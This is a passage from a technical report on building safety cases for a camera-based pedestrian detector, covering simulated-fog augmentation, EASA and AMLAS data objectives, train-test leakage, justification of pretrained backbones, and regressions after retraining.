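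In the introduction, ISO explains that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements to fit every system, so the specification concentrates on principles for building an argument for each project. According to Hawkins, developers must define a lifecycle for their data sets, analyse how gaps in the data could violate a safety requirement, and specify countermeasures. They must also be able to trace every data requirement to a safety requirement. For Ego, the added fog would be the countermeasure for the missing foggy images, and it would trace to the requirement to stop for pedestrians in all conditions within the ODD.

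Applied to that gap, the phases of the lifecycle might look like this:

| Phase | What Ego's developers would do |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Specify the fog densities and pedestrian distances that the data must cover |
| Design | Decide how many foggy images to record and how many to simulate |
| Implementation | Record, simulate and label the images |
| Verification | Check the finished set against the requirements |
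| Validation | Check that the set serves its purpose on real foggy roads |
| Maintenance | Update the set when conditions on the road turn out to be different |

The analysis of possible gaps continues through the first three phases, so a flaw in the fog software can lead to a new requirement. Abbaspour and colleagues also list nine properties that a data set should have. Several resemble the AMLAS criteria, but a separate one, independence, requires that no information leak between the training and test sets through shared sources or collection methods. Their examples of violations include splitting consecutive video frames between the two sets and collecting all the data on the same streets in the same weather.

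### What EASA expects

The data objectives in EASA's concept paper are useful for Ego because they deal directly with augmentation. EASA accepts that developers may need augmentation or synthetic data when the collected data are not complete or representative enough. The paper applies to aviation, so a car maker doesn't have to follow it, and even for aircraft it describes what the agency expects to accept in future, not binding rules.

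Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A complete data set covers every part of the ODD, while a representative one contains each condition about as often as it occurs in operation. Suppose fog makes up 2% of Ego's driving and the developers add it to half of their training images. The set now covers fog much better but represents ordinary driving worse. That may be sensible for training, but measuring the overall miss rate on such a set would give a distorted estimate.

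To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into small cells, each covering, for example, one range of brightness and one range of distance, and counting the data points in each cell. Augmentation can make this count misleading, because a thousand foggy copies of one video frame could fill an empty cell. Developers should therefore count original scenes as well as images. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report by Airbus Protect and two partners, tested several methods for assessing completeness and representativeness. None was sufficient on its own, and all required careful analysis by experts.

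EASA also expects developers to be able to trace each data set back to its sources through every intermediate version and reproduce every operation. For a foggy image, Ego's developers would need to record the original frame, the distance map, the fog density and brightness, the software version, and any random numbers used. If the training program creates new fog at every step, they would need to save enough information to recreate it. If they use a generative network, they would also need to keep its exact weights and instructions, and preferably the finished images.

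The test set should ideally consist of real data. Developers may add synthetic data where appropriate, and EASA gives the example of conditions at or beyond the limits of an aircraft's flight envelope. One exception is a surrogate model, which is a network that imitates an existing simulation, because the simulation provides the correct answers. This exception does not apply to Ego's detector, which has to find real people.

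### An argument for the detector in fog

Suppose that Ego's ODD includes fog with a visibility of at least 100 metres, and that the car hands over control in anything denser. The argument for training with simulated fog could then run as follows:

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In fog within the ODD, the detector meets its requirements for pedestrians when Ego is 50 metres from the crossing | The four steps below |
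| Assumption | The car recognises denser fog and hands over safely | A separate argument for the vehicle |
| Strategy | Show that the added fog was suitable and harmless, then test the finished detector in real fog | – |
| Step 1 | The simulated fog resembles real fog | Comparisons with photographs taken at a measured visibility |
| Step 2 | The labels are still true | Automatic checks and human review of a random sample |
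| Step 3 | No class is harmed | Results with and without the added fog, for each class, distance and type of weather |
| Step 4 | Real fog confirms the gain | Tests of both detectors on real foggy scenes that neither has seen |

Each of the four steps needs its own support. For step 1, the developers could photograph boards at known distances in real fog and compare the remaining contrast with the fog formula's prediction. This would test the formula's main prediction, but not the effects of droplets on the windscreen, the glow around headlights, or the patchiness common in natural fog.

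Published examples give little help with this step. In the BSI use case, Hawkins describes a sign detector trained on about 52,000 images from Germany. The data contained too little heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic images, made with simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. They checked a random sample of the generated images for relevance and accuracy. The use case does not describe any comparison of the simulated fog with real fog.

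Step 2 needs precise rules for the labels. Gauerhof and colleagues require each box to contain the whole pedestrian and to be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. If a distant pedestrian is 20 pixels wide, the box may be at most 22 pixels wide, so a generative network that shifts the pedestrian by three pixels could break the rule.

If fog makes a pedestrian invisible, the developers may exclude that pedestrian from the training loss but not from the test, since the car could still hit them. If people at the required distance are invisible in conditions within the operational design domain (ODD), the safety claim is false and the developers must change the ODD or the sensors.

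For step 3, Gauerhof and colleagues propose graphs that compare performance with original and augmented data and show the influence of each added feature. Their results also show that the name of a condition can easily mislead. For small, unobstructed pedestrians, the log-average miss rate was 39.30% in snow, better than the 46.78% for the whole data set. But the images showed snow only on the ground, not falling, so it would be wrong to cite this result in a safety case as evidence of robustness to snowfall.

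Step 4 is the most important, and it requires the developers to compare the finished detector with its requirements as well as with the earlier version. Suppose the detector fails in 30 of 100 real foggy encounters when trained without the added fog and in 20 when trained with it. The augmentation may well have helped, but a detector that fails in one encounter in five doesn't satisfy the claim.

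If the detector passes in a large and varied set of real foggy encounters, the realism of the training fog matters much less. If few real encounters are available, the other steps cannot make up for the shortage. With no failures in 60 independent encounters, the true failure rate could still be about 5%, at 95% confidence. The developers could then collect more data or make a narrower claim. Hawkins mentions the option of renegotiating the requirements so that the system only has to operate up to a certain level of fog.

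### Altered images for training and for testing

Realism matters more when simulated fog is used for testing than when it is used for training. If the fog in training images is unrealistic, the detector may gain nothing from it or even get worse, but a good test on real images can reveal this. The road experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues suggested that even rough imitations of glare and raindrops can be useful in training. In testing, the simulated fog is part of the evidence, so any difference from real fog can make the result wrong.

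The BSI use case includes both. People outside the development team prepare the verification images, which cover the extremes of each condition and some especially hard combinations, such as fog with partly hidden signs in low light. They use augmentation where they cannot obtain real images. The requirement is a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.9, and the chosen model achieves it up to a haze level of 0.5. Paterson and colleagues explain that if the haze expected in normal operation stays below 0.5, the developers may use this result in the safety argument to support the claim that the detector is robust enough.

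However, the use case does not relate a haze level of 0.5 to a visibility in metres, so it is unclear which real fogs the result covers. Its stated aim was for the detector to recognise stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but the use case reports no results for human drivers and no tests in real fog. The method, DeepCert, can also provide formal proofs, but these cover only the images in the verification set and the mathematical model of haze.

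Simulated tests are still useful for finding weaknesses. If Ego's detector loses a pedestrian at a fog density well within the ODD, the developers have a specific problem to investigate, whether in the detector or in the simulation. They can also add fog to the same scene in small steps to find the density at which detection fails, a controlled comparison that real fog rarely allows. A passed test is harder to interpret, particularly if the same software generated the fog in the training data.

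A test set full of difficult cases also gives a poor estimate of how often the detector will fail on the road. AMLAS does not require verification data to be balanced or complete, and expects difficult but realistic cases to be over-represented. EASA wants its data sets to be representative. Developers can satisfy both by reporting results for each condition and weighting them by how often the condition occurs:

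P(miss) = Σ_c P(c) · P(miss | c),

where c stands for a condition, such as clear weather or fog. Suppose that the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 10% in fog, and that 2% of encounters take place in fog. The overall miss rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10% = 1.18%. A test set with fog in half of its images would give 5.5%. The lower figure describes ordinary driving, but it almost hides the poor result in fog. Ego has to work in all conditions within its ODD, so the safety case needs the separate figures too.

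### Why altered copies are not new evidence

The developers also have to decide how many images they have really tested. EASA notes that the theoretical limits on a large neural network's error on unseen data are often too loose to be useful, but that testing can provide limits that do not depend on the size of the model. The simplest applies when a test ends without a failure. If the detector fails on each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

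(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 3,000 independent images and no failures, the failure rate is therefore at most about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Suppose the developers make ten altered versions of each image and the detector passes on all 30,000. Putting n = 30,000 into the formula would reduce the limit to 0.01%, but the formula requires independent images, and a detector that finds a pedestrian in one version of a street scene will probably find the pedestrian in most of the others.

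Survey statisticians use a standard correction for samples that come in groups. If N images consist of groups of m versions, and ρ is the correlation between failures on two versions of the same image, the effective number of independent images is about

n_eff = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With N = 30,000, m = 10 and ρ = 0.9, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1, and n_eff is about 3,300. Other correlations give these results:

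| Correlation ρ | Effective number of images | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.010% |
| 0.5 | about 5,450 | 0.055% |
| 0.9 | about 3,300 | 0.091% |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.100% |

At a correlation (ρ) of 0.9, the 27,000 additional images add about as much information as 300 independent ones. This figure is approximate because the correction describes the uncertainty of an average and does not give an exact confidence limit for a test without failures. Developers also cannot measure ρ from such a test, because there are no failures to correlate. Unless they have good evidence for a lower value from another test, it is safer to count only the 3,000 originals.

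Even the original images may not be independent. Ego's camera records 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but if each pedestrian takes ten seconds to cross, those frames show only ten encounters. If all ten are independent and the detector never fails, it could still fail in up to 26% of encounters. Gauerhof and colleagues report a similar limitation in JAAD, whose images come from only five locations, with most of the videos from one. For a claim about British roads, the developers should therefore count separate encounters at different crossings.

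Altered copies of scenes provide information about how the alteration affects detection. For example, applying ten fog densities to 3,000 scenes can show how quickly detection gets worse as fog thickens, provided the fog is realistic. But if none of the original scenes includes a person with an umbrella, the copies can't show how the detector will respond to one.

### Leakage between training and test data

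Augmenting images before splitting them into training and test sets can invalidate the test. Suppose developers make ten versions of each image, then randomly assign 80% of all the versions to training and 20% to testing. For a given test image, the chance that none of the other nine versions is in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Nearly every test image therefore shows a scene on which the detector has trained. With two versions of each image, this would still be true of 80% of the test images.

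Splitting data into training and test sets after augmenting it can cause leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the model during training and makes the score too high. In one of the AMLAS examples, Hawkins and colleagues describe a chest X-ray classifier that must tolerate rotations of up to 15 degrees, so its developers rotate each scan in steps of one degree. If they split the data afterwards, the classifier may be tested on a scan that differs by a single degree from one in its training set. A high score could then mean that the classifier has memorised the patient's scan.

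The remedy is to split the original recordings before augmenting the training part. For Ego, all frames from one recording, and preferably all recordings from one crossing, should stay together. The developers should make any altered test images only from originals in the test set. In the BSI use case, the developers set aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. Hawkins does not say whether images of the same physical sign stayed together, which a reviewer would need to know.

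Leakage can have a large effect even without augmentation. Abbaspour and colleagues cite research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two driving data sets whose training and test parts often show the same places. When the researchers separated the parts geographically, the measured performance of systems that draw maps from sensor data fell significantly. The results also cast doubt on some earlier conclusions about which designs worked best.

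EASA expects the test set to have no data point in common with the training and validation sets. A search for identical files could miss a foggy copy of a training image, because its pixel values differ from the original's. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a method that compares perceptual hashes, short codes that stay similar when two images look alike, but dense fog may change an image enough to defeat this method too. The record that EASA asks for is more reliable, because if every altered image is labelled with its original frame and recording, a simple program can check that no recording in the test set also appears in the training or validation set.

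If developers train a generative network on all their street scenes and then use it to create foggy training images, those images may leak details from the test scenes into the detector's training data. Developers should therefore set the test recordings aside before training either the generator or the detector.

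## How is a pretrained model justified in a safety argument?

Ego's developers can trace every artificially foggy image to a recording they made or chose. They usually cannot trace a downloaded backbone to its training images, because its publisher collected the images, trained the network and often released only the weights. Even if the images were available, there could be too many to inspect. DINOv3's publisher trained it on 1.7 billion images, and a person viewing one per second without a break would need about 54 years to see them all. The developers therefore have to justify a component whose training they did not control and cannot fully examine.

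### How engineers justify bought-in software

Safety engineers have long used software that another company wrote. Under DO-178C, the main guidance on aviation software, a developer who buys a program needs evidence comparable to the evidence for code written in-house: requirements, tests of each requirement and, for more critical software, a measurement of how much of the code those tests executed (structural coverage). If the tests never reach some lines, the engineers find out why. They remove lines that serve no requirement, but can keep lines that belong to another configuration of the product if they show that this deactivated code cannot run by accident. For cars, ISO 26262 also allows a "proven in use" argument, which relies on a long record of the same product working safely in similar conditions.

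Neither test coverage nor a record of past use works well as evidence for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Coverage therefore no longer reveals parts of the network that serve no requirement. A record of use doesn't help much because few users of a popular backbone need to detect distant pedestrians. Someone who uses it to sort holiday photographs has no reason to report that it misses people behind fences.

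### EASA's three objectives for reused models

The second issue of EASA's concept paper includes a section on reusing trained models. EASA warns that a model designed for one task and ODD may give inaccurate results or perform poorly in another. The section sets three objectives, RU-01 to RU-03.

Under RU-01, developers assess the impact of reusing a model before they build it into their component. The assessment has six parts, and most of them are awkward for a general-purpose backbone:

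| What the developers assess | The difficulty for Ego |
|---|---|
| Whether the model's intended behaviour suits the new use | The backbone computes general features, and nobody specified how it should treat pedestrians |
| Whether the old and new ODDs are compatible | The publisher may never have defined an ODD |
| Whether its performance meets the new requirements | Scores on everyday photographs do not give a miss rate at 50 metres |
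| Whether the technical documentation is adequate | A research paper may describe the upstream data only in outline |
| Whether licences or laws restrict its use | The licence may limit commercial use |
| How rigorous the development must be | A missed pedestrian can be fatal, so the standard is high |

The developers can assess performance by building a detector and testing it. If the pretrained model's publisher never defined an operational design domain (ODD), the developers cannot reconstruct one. The closest substitute is a list of the conditions for which the publisher reports results.

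RU-02 is a functional analysis, in which developers confirm that the model fits their component's requirements and architecture. For Ego, they could begin with image resolution. If the backbone divides an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a pedestrian 50 pixels tall and 20 pixels wide covers an area of about four patches. The head has to locate that person to within 50 centimetres using the features of those patches and their neighbours, so the developers should check that the features contain enough detail about position.

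Under RU-03, developers analyse the model's unused functions and prepare to deactivate them. EASA wrote RU-02 and RU-03 for commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) models, which developers obtain already trained, but also applies them to the model from which transfer learning starts.

The new training then has to meet nearly all the objectives of learning assurance, EASA's name for the planned activities that give confidence in a machine-learned component. Ego's developers would define the ODD, paying special attention to conditions that the original model's ODD did not include. They would collect, label and check the downstream data, though they might be exempt from one data-preparation objective. All fifteen of EASA's objectives for managing, training and verifying the model apply, as do those for installing it on the target computer. EASA also asks for special attention to the original model's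 version, documentation and quality assurance. To explain how the finished model works, the developers can reuse explanations of the original, but they have to add what the new training changed.

When developers use a COTS model without retraining it, EASA expects the supplier's documentation to cover several objectives about how the model learned. If the documentation falls short, those objectives apply in full. The text on transfer learning has no matching provision for upstream training. An assessor who reads the rules literally could therefore ask more about the origins of an unchanged model than about those of a retrained one.

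A frozen backbone with a new head fits both descriptions. EASA describes freezing the early layers as the general practice in transfer learning (it says "hyperparameters", but the method it gives, setting gradients to zero, freezes the weights). In the chest X-ray classifier described earlier, the new head had 0.03% as many weights as the frozen backbone. The learning objectives would clearly apply to training the head, but the only evidence for the backbone's weights might be whatever its publisher chose to write down. The developer should agree with the authority at the start on which set of rules covers the backbone.

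### Which functions of a backbone are unused?

For RU-03, EASA gives the example of a developer who uses only some of a complex model's functions, and it expects the developer to deactivate the rest. This is straightforward when a function has its own output. If Ego's developers download an ImageNet classifier, they can delete the head that sorts images into 1,000 classes. If they use the image half of CLIP, they can leave out the half that processes text.

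A function could also mean a group of units inside the network. But low activity does not show that a unit is unused, because the detector may need it in fog, which is also why pruning is risky.

The unwanted response to fences is harder still, because it may have no units of its own. Let p be the strength of the evidence for a pedestrian and q the strength of the evidence for a fence. One unit computes p + q and another computes p − q. The head multiplies them by a and b and adds the results:

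a(p + q) + b(p − q) = (a + b)p + (a − b)q.

Both units carry evidence for pedestrians, so neither is unused. If the developers delete one, the other still responds to fences. They can instead cancel the response by making a equal to b. But images without fences, where q = 0, determine only the sum a + b, so the developers need images with fences to make a and b equal.

The cancellation is also less reliable in a real network, where units usually apply a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. With a = b = 1, a pedestrian in the open (p = 1, q = 0) scores 1 + 1 = 2. A pedestrian behind a light fence (p = 1, q = 0.5) scores 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the fence appears to have no effect. But a dense fence with nobody behind it (p = 0, q = 2) also scores 2 + 0 = 2, so the car stops for the fence. A test that used only pedestrians behind light fences would have missed this error.

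Ego's developers can therefore meet RU-03 for outputs that they can remove. For behaviours that share weights with pedestrian detection, they have no established way to show deactivation in the software engineering sense. At most, they can list the unwanted behaviours, test whether each one changes the finished detector's output, and declare what remains as a known limitation. An assessor might accept this evidence, but it is weaker than showing that a block of code cannot run.

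RU-03 applies to the original model, but later fine-tuning can revive a backdoor that pruning had weakened. The developers should therefore repeat the analysis on the finished detector.

### Does the origin of the weights matter?

Developers can deal with upstream training they did not control in two ways. They can require assurance for the model's lineage itself, meaning its data, training code and earlier versions, or they can treat the pretrained weights as a starting point and verify only the finished model.

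The case for assuring the lineage begins with the purpose of learning assurance. Under EASA's definition, quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers must show that they have identified and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. Pretraining is part of that process, and makes up most of it when the backbone is frozen. EASA (2026) also writes, in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, that a machine-learning model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it.

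Testing alone cannot show that a pretrained model has a very low failure rate. A test on 3,000 independent images without a failure supports a claim that the rate is below about 0.1%, but not that it is lower still. Aviation relies on a disciplined development process partly for this reason. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case in the United States that fits this view. Collins Aerospace agreed with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company described in its submission how it had collected and curated the training data, even though the pilot makes the decision. A developer who used a downloaded backbone could not describe the pretraining data in the same way.

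However, the car runs one fixed set of weights, and the safety requirement concerns what those weights do. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to focus on the fixed model that runs in operation. EASA also accepts that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. One could treat pretraining as such a tool and the finished detector as its output.

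Strictly requiring a complete record of a model's training data could even make cars less safe. Hardly anyone can document each of billions of web images, so developers might have to train from scratch on their own smaller collections. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, networks trained from scratch made far more errors on rare classes. A complete record also doesn't prevent bad behaviour. Gauerhof and colleagues could examine every video in JAAD, but a detector trained from scratch on those videos could still learn to rely on zebra-crossing stripes.

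However, the comparison with a tool depends on full verification, and nobody can fully verify a detector that has to handle every possible street scene. Pretrained weights can also bias a model's predictions. In the fence experiment by Salman and colleagues, the pretrained weights skewed predictions even after full fine-tuning.

How well each approach works depends on the kind of inherited behaviour. If the developers suspect a spurious cue, they should test the finished model, for example on three thousand images of pedestrians behind fences to see whether the detector often misses them. A record of the upstream data can't show this, but it can help them decide what to test. For instance, they could see from a list of ImageNet's classes that it includes chain-link fences.

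Both approaches are weak if nobody suspects the cue. EASA expects developers to evaluate the model's performance over all pairs of ODD parameters. For the road-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues describe, this means testing 183 pairs of levels instead of 1,728 full combinations. This is a practical way to find weaknesses that involve two conditions, such as fog in low light, but it covers a cue such as a fence only if the developers include it as an ODD parameter.

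Developers also need to test the finished detector for adversarial weaknesses, and to design those tests they need to know which pretrained backbone it was built on. An attacker would use the public backbone to prepare an adversarial pattern, so the testers should do the same.

A pretrained model's lineage is especially useful as evidence about backdoors, because ordinary tests reveal little about them. A backdoored model can perform almost as well as a clean one when the trigger is absent. A publisher can make a backdoor harder to plant by controlling who can add data and by signing every version. These controls give only partial protection if the data come from the open web, because an attacker can post images for the publisher to collect.

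Verifying each finished model separately does not address the risk of a shared backbone, because two detectors can each pass every test and still have the same blind spot. To support a joint failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence, developers would need about three million independent encounters in which the two never failed together. With almost no effort, they can identify the risk immediately from a record showing that both detectors came from the same backbone. Different origins would not prove that the detectors fail independently, however, because separately trained networks also make many of the same errors.

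Evidence of performance should come from the finished detector, but the detector cannot replace the pretrained model's lineage as evidence about backdoors and shared failures. Lineage matters more when the backbone stays frozen, because downstream training is then less able to correct flaws in the pretrained weights.

### Upstream data under AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 and the SCSC objectives

AMLAS has no separate stage for pretrained models, so developers have to fit them into its stages for data and model learning. Its data criteria are a poor fit for the pretraining images, because a web collection is not relevant to British crossings in the way AMLAS intends and nobody can check 1.7 billion images for balance. A more convincing approach is to treat the backbone as a design choice in the model-learning stage and justify it by comparing the resulting detector with alternatives.

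The upstream data still matters when the developers verify the detector. AMLAS requires verification data that played no part in development, and a web collection may include the public images on which the developers plan to test. Without a list of the upstream images, they cannot check for overlap. A simple solution is to test on scenes recorded after the backbone's release, such as street scenes filmed in 2026 for a model published in August 2025.

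Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers trace each data requirement to a safety requirement. Ego's developers can do this for the street scenes they collect, but not for the web images used to pretrain a general backbone, because its publisher did not collect them to meet a safety requirement for driving. The developers can instead treat each known weakness of the backbone as a gap that their own data must fill. For example, if the backbone performs poorly on images with umbrellas, the requirement to stop for every pedestrian would create a requirement for images of people with umbrellas.

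The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network for safety engineers, publishes assurance objectives for autonomous systems (SCSC-153B). SCSC (2022) defines training data as the part of a data set used to develop the algorithm. On a plain reading, this includes the upstream images, because they helped to determine the weights. One objective is that the system tolerates operational inputs that are inconsistent with the training inputs. This objective is ambiguous for a pretrained model, since fog may be common in the upstream images and absent from the downstream ones. The head was trained only on the downstream images, so Ego's developers should treat fog as unfamiliar until tests show otherwise.

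SCSC lets developers argue, with evidence, that an objective needs only superficial treatment in their project. They would probably have to make this argument for the upstream data. SCSC does not yet consider its objectives "proven through use", although several projects have applied them.

### Aviation rules in late 2026

EASA is turning its guidance into regulation, but the process is unfinished. It published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. EASA's summary describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second notice would follow in 2026 and apply this general framework to the regulations of individual aviation domains. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*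 (Ryan, 10 September 2026) described the agency as moving toward such domain-specific requirements. EASA's paper for the September conference lists the first notice among the agency's recent work but does not mention a second.

EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Issue 02 remains the latest completed version, so RU-01 to RU-03 are still the objectives to work from.

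Industry is writing its own standard, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983 and the European body EUROCAE as ED-324. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an overview of the seventh draft, the first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's page for the committee, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and example applications are due in mid-2027.

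Neither EASA's summary of the NPA nor the overview of the standard sets out rules for reused models. It is also unclear whether the standard would cover a detector built on a backbone like Ego's. The standard's first issue is planned to cover only supervised learning, in which the training data have labels. DINOv3 learned from unlabelled images, and only the detector's downstream training would use labels.

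The first issue also excludes the most critical functions, those at design assurance levels A and B. Aviation engineers assign these levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not accept learned components at levels A and B at first either. Cars use a different scale, but a missed pedestrian can be fatal, so a comparable aircraft function that depended on one learned detector would probably be excluded. Adding a second channel might reduce the system's dependence on each detector, but the safety argument would then need evidence that the two don't fail in the same situations.

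### An argument for Ego's backbone

Ego's developers might choose a public backbone trained on unlabelled web images, keep it frozen and train a new detection head on their own street scenes. A second detector, which uses lidar, can also make the car brake. The argument for the backbone could then contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence the developers can provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
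| They know which model they are using | The publisher's signed hash, the version and the published description of the training | A full record of the upstream images |
| The backbone suits the task (RU-01 and RU-02) | Comparison with other backbones and with training from scratch, at 50 metres and in real fog | An ODD from the publisher |
| Unused functions do not affect the output (RU-03) | Removal of the original head, and tests with and without each suspected cue | A way to find cues that nobody suspects |
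| The new training was sound | The developers' own data records, training logs and checks of the labels | Nothing in principle, but this covers only the head |
| The finished detector meets its requirements | Tests on real encounters recorded after the backbone's release | Enough encounters in rare conditions |
| The backbone contains no backdoor | Scans for triggers, and the publisher's security procedures | Any method that can rule out a backdoor |
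| The two detectors rarely fail together | Records of their separate origins, and joint tests | Enough encounters to support a very low rate |

The developers can argue most strongly for the new training and for performance in common conditions, because they control the data. The comparison under RU-02 should include a detector with the same head on a different backbone. If the developers have only the chosen detector's total miss rate, they cannot tell whether a weakness comes from the backbone or from their street scenes, and so whether to replace the backbone or collect more data.

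Developers can feasibly support the claim about unused functions only for a short list of cues. At about 3,000 independent images per cue, 20 cues would need 60,000 images, many of which the developers would have to stage or search for. They should therefore start with objects that often stand near crossings, such as fences, umbrellas and pushchairs, and explain in the safety case how they chose them. The written claim should name these cues, because a claim of "no unwanted behaviour" would go well beyond the evidence.

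The developers can claim that they verified the source of the backbone file, that named scanners found no trigger, and that the publisher follows stated security procedures, but they should not claim that the backbone has no backdoor. Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is easier if the safety case also describes what would happen if a trigger worked. For example, a sticker that makes one camera detector miss a pedestrian is less dangerous when a lidar detector with a different origin can still stop the car.

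This makes the claim about joint failures especially important. A fleet of 100 test cars, each meeting 100 pedestrians a day, would take 300 days to collect three million encounters. Supporting a joint failure rate of one in 10,000 would take only 30,000 encounters, or three days, provided the two detectors never failed together. But three days of driving would include little variety in weather and perhaps no fog, so the developers would have to spread the encounters over different seasons and places. If the vehicle's safety target is stricter than one in 10,000, they would need a much longer test or another form of protection, such as approaching crossings more slowly.

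## What must be shown again when the model is retrained?

Ego's safety case describes one fixed set of weights. Its developers will eventually want to replace them, perhaps after filming more British crossings or when the backbone's publisher releases a better version. Every test result in the safety case then refers to a detector that is no longer in the car. A higher average score doesn't solve this, because the new detector may still fail in situations the old one handled.

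Suppose that the developers run both versions on the same 10,000 test images. The old detector errs on 500 and the new one on 400, but 150 of the new errors are on images that the old detector got right:

| | New detector right | New detector wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector right | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| Old detector wrong | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The update corrected 250 errors and introduced 150 new ones. If most of the new errors are on images of people in fog, the claim that the detector works in fog may now be false, even though the overall error rate fell from 5% to 4%. Other software in the car may also depend on the old detector's behavior. For example, engineers may have tuned the program that follows pedestrians from frame to frame to tolerate gaps in the old detector's output.

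### Regressions behind a better average

Software engineers call it a regression when something that worked before an update no longer works after it. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, apply the idea to image classifiers. They call an image that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of all test images that flip this way, which is 150/10,000, or 1.5%, in the example. They also compare it with the rate to expect if the two models made their errors independently:

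relative NFR = NFR / [(1 − e_old) · e_new],

where e_old and e_new are the two error rates. Here that gives 0.015 / (0.95 × 0.04) ≈ 0.39, so the new detector introduced about 39% as many regressions as an unrelated model with the same accuracy would have.

Yan and colleagues measured negative flips after several kinds of update. The first four rows use ImageNet, and the last uses a collection of plant and animal photographs. All figures are in per cent:

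| Update | Old error | New error | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network trained again from new random weights | 30.24 | 30.29 | 6.44 |
| Larger network (ResNet-18 to ResNet-50) | 30.24 | 25.85 | 4.89 |
| Twice as many images per class, trained from scratch | 28.58 | 23.65 | 3.98 |
| Twice as many images per class, old model fine-tuned | 28.58 | 24.92 | 3.28 |
| Same pretrained weights fine-tuned a second time | 40.69 | 41.06 | 7.77 |

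Repeating the training changed which images the network got wrong, although its accuracy stayed almost the same. Starting from the old model's weights reduced these changes only slightly. The networks are old and have high error rates, so the percentages do not apply to Ego, but its developers can make the same comparison in an afternoon if they have kept the old detector.

To reduce negative flips, Yan and colleagues use focal distillation, which adds a penalty to the loss when the new model's outputs differ from the old model's. The penalty has six times as much weight on training images that the old model got right. When they trained the same network again, focal distillation cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% but raised the new model's error from 30.29% to 30.47%. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports many negative flips when fine-tuned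 models are updated with more data, and proposes averaging the old and new weights.

Robustness can regress too. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, compared seven classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial attacks. They attacked each model separately and counted the images on which the old model withstood the attack but the new one did not. Even when the new model was more robust on average, these made up about 2% to 6% of the test images. In one update, the error under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, but 6.30% of the images became vulnerable.

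Focal distillation reduced that update's ordinary negative flips from 3.34% to 1.20%, but the share of newly vulnerable images rose sharply to 26.10%, probably because this fine-tuning did not include adversarial examples. Angioni and colleagues' method, which includes them, brought the two rates to 2.30% and 6.00%. Ego's developers should therefore count regressions separately for each kind of robustness claimed in the safety case.

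Comparing the two detectors image by image also makes it easier to detect harm in a small group. Suppose 200 test images each show a distant pedestrian in fog, and the new detector misses 25 pedestrians the old one found but finds 10 the old one missed. Only these 35 images carry information about the difference between the detectors. If the update had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, provided the images are independent. The developers would have good reason to reject or investigate the update. If they retrain to correct these errors, they need new images for the next verification.

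### Transfer assurance

The safest response to retraining is to repeat the whole assurance process. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, describe this as current practice, because nobody can reliably predict how even a small change in the training data will affect a model. They propose a three-stage process called transfer assurance, intended to keep the work proportionate to the change. The idea comes from transfer learning, and engineers keep parts of the safety case fixed while they reassess the rest.

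During initial development, the developers build the component and its safety case with AMLAS. They then identify which changes to the safety case's assumptions or context would invalidate its argument, and design monitors for those changes. Suppose they argued that a classifier's error rate is acceptable because the car meets a certain kind of object only once in ten hours. A monitor can count how often the classifier reports that object and raise an alarm if it becomes more common. Other monitors use knowledge of the world, such as that a pedestrian cannot vanish from one video frame to the next, or that a car whose GPS places it on a British motorway is unlikely to pass a genuine 30 mph sign.

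**Change analysis.** When an alarm goes off or a developer wants to improve the model, the next step is to assess how the change affects the safety case. Picardi and colleagues expect people to do this because it takes judgement. If Ego meets denser fog than its developers assumed, they could restrict where the car drives instead of retraining the model, and revise the safety case to match. If they do retrain, they should plan the training and the new assurance work together, so that a narrow change to the model needs only a narrow review.

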